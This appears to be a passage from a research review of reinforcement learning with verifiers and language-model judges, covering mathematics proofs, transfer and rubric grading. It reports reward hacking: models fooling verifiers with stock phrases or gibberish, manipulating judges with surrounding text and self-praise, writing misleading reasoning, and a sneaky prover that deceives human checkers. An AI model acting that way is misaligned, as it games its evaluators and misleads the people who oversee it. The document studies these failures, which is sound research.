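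Yu and colleagues also trained copies of the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the direct copies scored about five points higher on average than the reasoning copies. On tasks where either measure ended high, the reasoning copies were 18 points ahead. So the model had learned the first group of tasks, but not through the reasoning it wrote. There was no verifier gap, because the verifier had accepted no wrong answers. But a reader who relied on the reasoning to understand how the model worked would have been misled.

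Wen and colleagues' theorem helps explain this. If a model can answer just as well without reasoning, the reward no longer favours sound reasoning, because it leads to the correct answer no more often than unsound reasoning does.

The theorem also predicts that reasoning will improve on tasks that require it. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. In ReasoningGym, they found that the two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The accuracy gain on MATH was 45 points, so whether the task requires reasoning may matter more than the size of the gain.

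They tried two remedies. For eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, they fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning by o3-mini, without the final answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
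| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model could evidently learn to reason usefully about these tasks, but rewarding its final answers hadn't led it to do so.

The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward and needs no worked examples. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the reasoning with such restatements removed, and SR still rose. GPT-4o-mini both assigned the SR reward and scored the result, so the model may partly have learned to write reasoning that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. But CIR, which doesn't use GPT-4o-mini, also rose.

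### Olympiad proofs

Competition mathematics offers a natural test of the same question. The AIME asks only for a number, while the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for complete proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, starting within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts graded each solution out of 7. The researchers also had language models grade the same solutions, with a correct solution and a marking scheme to guide them. These are some of the average totals out of 42:

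| Model | Graded by experts | Graded by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

Most of these models did very well when only the final answer counted. In their proofs they made unjustified leaps and called essential steps trivial, and they almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

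Petrov and colleagues trace some of the mistakes to training on final answers. Many models put an answer in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof. On one problem, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions, then boxed only the number 2. Models also assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would always hold, which is often good enough when only the answer counts. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test any model before and after such training. USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the change in grading doesn't fully explain the low scores. Grading both the answers and the proofs for one set of problems would separate the effect of grading from the effect of difficulty.

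Scores on full proofs have risen sharply since then. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned 35 of 42 points. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, became the first to get full marks, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Xiaohongshu said it had sent the model's solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

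Language models now do some of the grading as well. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists a score of 36 out of 42 for the model MiniMax M3. Two strong models grade each proof against a rubric written by human experts, and the lower score counts. Taking the lower score protects against one overgenerous grader, but not against a mistake that both make. In the 2025 results, o4-mini's grades were much closer to the experts' than o3-mini's were, but o4-mini gave solutions by OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than it gave others, relative to the experts' marks. The IMO marks are therefore stronger evidence than a score from model graders.

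### Rewarding the proof itself

Some developers have stopped rewarding only the final answer. Some have trained models on Lean proofs, as DeepSeek and Meituan did. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained to write proofs in ordinary language. The researchers wanted a verifier that could judge a proof without seeing a correct solution, since open problems have no known solution.

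Experts graded a sample of model-written proofs. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof got 0. The researchers then trained a language model to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. If the output had the right format, the reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted grade and $s$ is the expert grade.

But a grade is also a final answer, so the same problem arose with the verifier, which could correctly give a bad proof 0 while making up the faults it reported. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist and support the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the fault lists, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before.

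The prover writes a proof and then assesses it. If the format is right, its reward is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own grade, and $m$ is the quality of the self-assessment. With a perfect $m$ of 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
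| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof fails, the prover gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success. This discourages the false claims of success that Petrov and colleagues had seen in nearly every model. The prover's best strategy is to find and fix any faults before finishing.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers ran many verifications of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the verifications that gave a proof its lowest grade, the proof received that grade. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced the human graders.

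Mathematicians graded the final model's competition proofs, so the grades were independent of the verifier that had provided the training reward. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. For problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

These results also relied on a lot of search. The model started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues don't report how a model trained on final answers performs with the same amount of search, so it is unknown how much the new reward contributed. Their comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems is weaker evidence because they used their own verifier to grade it.

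New theorems are evidence of competence beyond anything a training verifier has checked. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove. No answer key existed for these problems, so the models can't have learned the answers from one. A test called First Proof gives some idea of how often models fail, which a list of successes doesn't show. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems right, depending on how strictly one judges the borderline answers. Paid experts graded the proofs and accepted those with minor flaws that looked easy to repair. Developers have disclosed little about how they trained the leading models, so the new theorems can't show whether the ability came from rewards for answers, rewards for proofs or something else.

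### From one field to another

Training on answers in one field could also teach reasoning that helps in others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two ways, first by comparing 18 published models with the versions their developers started from, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, and knowledge-based subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the fields a model had trained on and lowered it by 3.2 points in the others.

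Three models account for all of that average loss. Each lost between 23 and 28 points outside its training fields. The other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points outside their fields and 1.2 points within them. Still, 13 of the 18 models had a better result in their own fields than elsewhere, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Some of the largest changes may have come from the answer format. The 7-billion-parameter version of one coding model lost 23 points outside its field, while the 14-billion version gained 24. A finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Guessing would get about a third right, so the grading program probably failed to recognise most of the model's answers before and after training.

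Published models differ in many ways besides the fields they were trained on, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took a small Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts and used GRPO to train three copies of it on 40,000 problems each.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Programming | Knowledge-based subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Improved | Improved | Got worse |
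| Programming | Weak or inconsistent effect | Improved | Got worse |
| Knowledge-based subjects | Improved | No clear change | Got worse |

The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points across the other two fields. A Llama model trained the same way gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in the other fields, and both gains were statistically significant. The difference between these changes was about five points for both models, but training on mathematics helped Llama a little in the other fields.

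Hu and colleagues conclude that skills carry over between fields with similar patterns of reasoning, such as mathematics and programming. They suggest that knowledge-based reasoning helps with mathematics because it includes the simpler, more structured kind. Another explanation, based on the random-reward experiments, is that Qwen models can improve at mathematics under almost any reward. The third copy also got worse at knowledge-based tasks, so it is hard to say that it learned knowledge-based reasoning.

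### What transfer depends on

Besides similar reasoning, transfer seems to depend on how familiar the model already is with the new field, how hard the problems are, and whether the model can sometimes solve them by reasoning before training.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, studied familiarity using Guru, a dataset covering six fields. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another field. They improved at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and working out what a program does mainly when they were trained on that kind of problem.

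Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained far more of the first three fields, so almost any further training could bring out what the models had already learned. That fits the results with random rewards, but the researchers didn't measure how much of each field was in the data. Science scores improved in their experiment, while scores in knowledge-based subjects fell in Hu and colleagues'. This may be because science questions often require calculation, or because Cheng and colleagues started from models that had only been pretrained, which had more room to improve.

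In the dispute over pass@k, they also argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills in less familiar fields. Their example is the Zebra Puzzle, in which the solver fills in a grid from a set of clues. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on all six fields scored 39.4%, while three similar models trained mostly on mathematics or science scored between 0.07% and 1%. But the test gives partial credit, and even a grid filled in at random would usually have some correct entries. The other models' near-zero scores therefore suggest that the grading program often couldn't read their answers, so some of the 39.4% may come from learning the answer format.

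Problem difficulty mattered in both training and testing. Scores on easier mathematics and programming tests improved after training in other fields, while scores on harder ones such as AIME improved much less. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on only the harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% instead of 15.8% on AIME, but 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems. Training on a mixture of all six fields did at least as well in each field as training on that field alone, although the mixture contained six times as many problems.

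*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model's initial ability matters. Its problems describe ten yes-or-no variables and how they affect one another. The model must calculate the probability that one variable has a given value after observing another (association), after someone sets another to a fixed value (intervention), or if a variable had taken a different value (counterfactual). The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on one kind of question and tested them on all three.

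One study compared RLVR with fine-tuning on the correct answers. Among models with at least seven billion parameters, those trained with RLVR did better on kinds of question they hadn't trained on. They made fewer errors in deriving formulas and more often broke a long calculation into small steps. But only the RLVR models wrote out their reasoning, which explains part of the difference. On association and intervention questions, even a 32-billion-parameter model given neither kind of training beat the fine-tuned model of the same size when it wrote out its reasoning.

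Before training, the three-billion-parameter models tried the calculation but rarely got it right. After RLVR, they usually skipped it and gave an answer. As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the reward for final answers encouraged reasoning only where it helped the model get the answer right. Counterfactual questions seem to have been too hard for all the models. None of the reasoning the researchers read used the right method, and a hint describing the method made little difference.

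### Reasoning that another model can continue

*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that depends on whether the reasoning helps another model. The method, reinforcement learning with transferable reward (RLTR), cuts each transcript off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length. A second model with frozen weights, the receiver, continues from there, and the policy gets a reward if the receiver reaches the right answer.

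In the main experiment, the policy earned a reward of 1 if the receiver reached the right answer and only 0.1 if its own answer was right, apart from a small reward for format. It could therefore earn the reward of 1 even when its own answer was wrong, as long as its reasoning led the receiver to the right one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,000 MATH problems, with a smaller Qwen model as the receiver.

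| Test and measure | Before training | RLVR | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, single answer | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| MATH-500, majority vote of 64 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| MATH-500, at least one of 64 correct | 95.2 | 92.2 | 95.0 |
| AIME 2024, single answer | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| AMC 2023, majority vote of 64 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| GPQA (science), single answer | 32.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

RLTR did better than RLVR on every test, including the science test, and used about 7% more computation per training step. It also avoided most of the loss of variety that RLVR caused. The results with a Llama policy were mixed. RLTR scored 63.4% in a majority vote over 64 answers, compared with 59.8% for RLVR, but 45.0% on single answers, compared with 50.0%.

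The receiver may sometimes have had little reasoning to do, because a transcript cut off at 90% can already contain the answer. Yu and colleagues' SR measure removes the answer, but this method has no step that does. When a transcript contains the answer, the transfer reward is close to an ordinary reward for the final answer.

The benefit also depended on which model continued the reasoning during training. When a Llama model with three billion parameters replaced the Qwen receiver, the Qwen policy scored 74.0% on single MATH-500 answers, below ordinary RLVR. With a Qwen receiver half that size, it scored 77.6%. The Llama receiver may be worse at mathematics, or the policy may have learned to write reasoning that suits other Qwen models. Lee and colleagues measured how well the reasoning transferred using the same Qwen receiver that was used to compute the reward in training. Testing it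 with a receiver from another model family would show whether the reasoning had become clearer in general or only to that Qwen receiver.

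## Training against one judge and scoring with others

The most direct way to test the effect of changing the verifier is to train a model on one judge's verdicts and then score it with judges not used in training.

### Rules and models as checkers of mathematics

In mathematics, the training verifier can compare answers with a key using either fixed rules or a language model. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of both kinds, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Two people checked 200 of those verdicts and nearly always agreed with them.

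When the rule-based checkers erred, they mostly rejected correct answers. On one of the harder datasets, they recognised only 78% of a strong model's correct answers. The problem gets worse as models improve, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. It is worse still outside mathematics, where Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers recognise only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

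Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model review every answer that the rules rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and scored it on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the best average scores from each run:

| Training verifier | Graded by rules | Graded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Rules only | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Rules, then a general model | 58.3 | 60.4 |
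| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned to verify | 58.1 | 59.9 |

Adding the general model raised the score by 3.2 points with the rules as the grader and by 2.0 points with GPT-4o, so some of the apparent benefit depended on the grader.

The last row gives the run's best score, not its final one, so it doesn't show the run's collapse. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier jumped, but GPT-4o's verdicts didn't improve and the model's accuracy fell. The model had learned to answer with a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted.

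Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on ordinary answers. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a slightly larger share of those it accepted were correct. But it also became easier to fool. One family of stock phrases, which assert that the answer is right, fooled it 35% of the time, up from 22%. Verifiers that gave a verdict without reasoning first were almost never fooled by the tricks in the main comparison.

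Stock phrases also work on much larger judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs shrank to one such phrase. As with the planted trigger words, the judge's accuracy on normal answers is a poor predictor of this problem.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

For open-ended questions in medicine and science, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular question. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

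$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. An answer that meets only the first should earn 0.5, but it earns 0.7 if the judge wrongly credits the third as well.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 score the same answers with the same rubrics, but did not use the panel's scores as rewards.

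Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N},$$

where $N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J$ is 1 for one that the whole panel rejects.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
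| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected by the panel, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, best and final (medical runs) | 0.293, then 0.277 | 0.319, then 0.316 |

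When the weak judge was used for training, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, but the two rose together with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of rejected credits again rose by about 25 points. Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, although another language model (GPT-4.1) did the grading.

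The 65% leaves out criteria that the judge was already crediting, so it isn't the share of the model's total reward that was false. It could also rise without any change in how the judge grades, because once a model meets the easy criteria, the remaining ones are harder and more of the new credits will be mistakes. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the strong judge used the same rubrics and its share didn't rise.

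The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, they credited something the answer never stated, or they accepted a related point in place of the required one. An example of the first is that a judge might accept an answer that gives only a drug's dose when the criterion also requires its main risk. The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

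Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale that gives equal weight to passes and failures, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 75 or 76. So judges only four to six points apart had very different effects in training. The strong judge also matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so it may have been right in some of the cases where the panel overruled it.

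Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with a different scoring judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and benchmarks the model hadn't trained on. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. In their medical run with an eight-billion-parameter model, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score for the model fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

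Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, but scores still fell after peaking. Stopping the ordinary runs at their peaks would have produced better models than continuing to train with criteria dropped, though a developer would need a trustworthy signal to know when to stop.

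### A signal for when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no second judge. They show the model the rubric and have it write answers $y$ to a question $x$. They then compare how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric $C$ in its prompt:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_\theta(y|x,C)}{\text{length of }y}.$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.4. $\Delta$ moves towards zero as the model becomes more likely to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, $\Delta$ peaked partway through training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

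The three sizes of medical model scored between 0.45% and 1.81% lower with the panel when training stopped at the peak of the training reward instead of the peak of the panel's score. By that measure, the extra training with the weak judge was mostly wasted but did little damage.

When the original model could see the rubric, the panel scored its answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, far higher than any trained model scored without seeing it. So the original model could already meet most of the criteria if it knew them, which suggests that much of what training could add was a better guess at what the rubric would contain. But many criteria state facts that a good answer should include, so the model may also have copied facts it didn't know from the rubric.

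### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To separate the judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The medical model trained with the weak judge lost more than twice as much in overall quality.

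The rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of their weight, and criteria that reward it for avoiding errors or other faults made up 8.6%. The facts an answer should contain are easy to list, but there are too many possible false or irrelevant statements to list them all. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became 2.8 times as long and included more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

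The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either, because their instructions were to score conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and mark down long lists that contained mistakes. Judges with other instructions might have liked the longer answers more. The HealthBench scores, which are based on doctors' rubrics, also rose in the same run, although those rubrics mostly reward content too. Asking doctors which answers they would rather give a patient would be a better test than any of these scores.

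### Judges that make the same mistakes

Stronger judges have so far looked like at least a partial remedy, but in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where a better training judge made the problem harder to see. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's scores, used these models as training judges, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results.

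When the training judges gave a score without reasoning first, the trained models eventually earned nearly perfect scores from them but poor scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Larger training judges only delayed this. When the training judges had learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that training had worked.

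The researchers then read 100 outputs from one of these models, trained from Llama-3.1-8B. The model consistently avoided the task and surrounded its reply with text that led the judge to score it highly. The researchers rewrote the scoring judge's instructions several times but couldn't counter the trick. The outputs also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. On creative writing, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

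This result didn't hold for every model, since two Qwen models trained in the same way did less well on Arena-Hard. Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't separate the two kinds of judge either. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more than a four-billion-parameter judge that did (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Models trained against two judges that learned to reason without copying GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning also failed in the ordinary way, getting high marks only from the training judge. A likely explanation is that judges that copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so whatever fooled them fooled GPT-OSS-120B too.

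Judges can share weaknesses without one having copied another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation $\rho$ of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

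$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{3}{1+2\times0.56}\approx1.4.$$

Suppose two judges are each wrong on a share $p=0.08$ of items. With that correlation, both are wrong on $p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$, or about 4.8% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, because frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. Adding five smaller open models to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the smaller models were much less accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges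 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

Nobody had trained a model to exploit the judges in these two studies. Training probably makes shared errors a bigger problem, because it moves the model towards outputs that the training judge gets wrong, and a scoring judge with correlated errors is likely to get them wrong too. Disagreement between judges is therefore better evidence than agreement, which may come from a shared error. If GPT-4o-mini credits a criterion that the whole panel rejects, either it or the panel must be wrong.

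Scoring a model with a different judge can still hide damage from training if both judges favor the same feature. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a bonus to a judge's score for a harmless-looking feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after between 68 and 478 steps. It took longest when the feature tended to accompany worse answers, much as with Egashira and colleagues' trigger phrases. In one run, a model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7% on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3% for a model trained without the bonus. Yet it scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 10.5% compared with 8.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gave higher scores to self-praise.

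### Solutions written for a weaker checker

The best evidence that learning to satisfy one judge can help a model satisfy another comes from prover-verifier games. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models on school mathematics problems with known answers. They wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning easy for a person to check.

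Training at first rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

The game adds a small verifier and gives the prover two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, wrong solutions that convince it. Each round has two steps:

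1. The researchers train a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including those from earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover against this verifier, in both roles.

A helpful solution's reward depends on how far its verifier score is above the batch average. A solution two points above average gets +2 if its answer is correct and −2 if its answer is wrong. Any solution with a below-average score gets −1. The sneaky role reverses the signs for correct and wrong answers. Because the reward uses the answer key, the helpful prover can't gain from a convincing mistake, whereas it could with an ordinary judge.

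Over the rounds, people got faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though the reward used no human verdicts. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those from before training and were correct much more often. So what the prover had learned from the small verifier carried over to human readers, at least on easy problems.

The sneaky prover's wrong solutions also became harder for people to catch, but this result comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. If the result holds, training against a small verifier can teach a model how to mislead people.

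The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers attacked it with new provers, including some rewarded only for getting high scores from it, as in ordinary training with a judge. Some attacks on verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute kept succeeding until the fourth round. Against verifiers ten times larger than these, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. However, training with a verifier as large as the prover produced solutions that were accurate but hard for people to follow.

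Training for legibility lowered accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy in that experiment at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. They tried to avoid the loss by training one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and then training another, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer.

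| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game may be too favourable to the translator, because the prover in the ordinary game had to write a checkable solution straight away, with no room for rough work. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have caused part of that prover's low score.

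Because the translations keep the solver's answers, about 43% of them end in a wrong answer. The translations became shorter and better organised over the rounds, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them. Such a test would need to include the wrong solutions, because a tidy explanation of a wrong answer could be harder to reject than a messy one.
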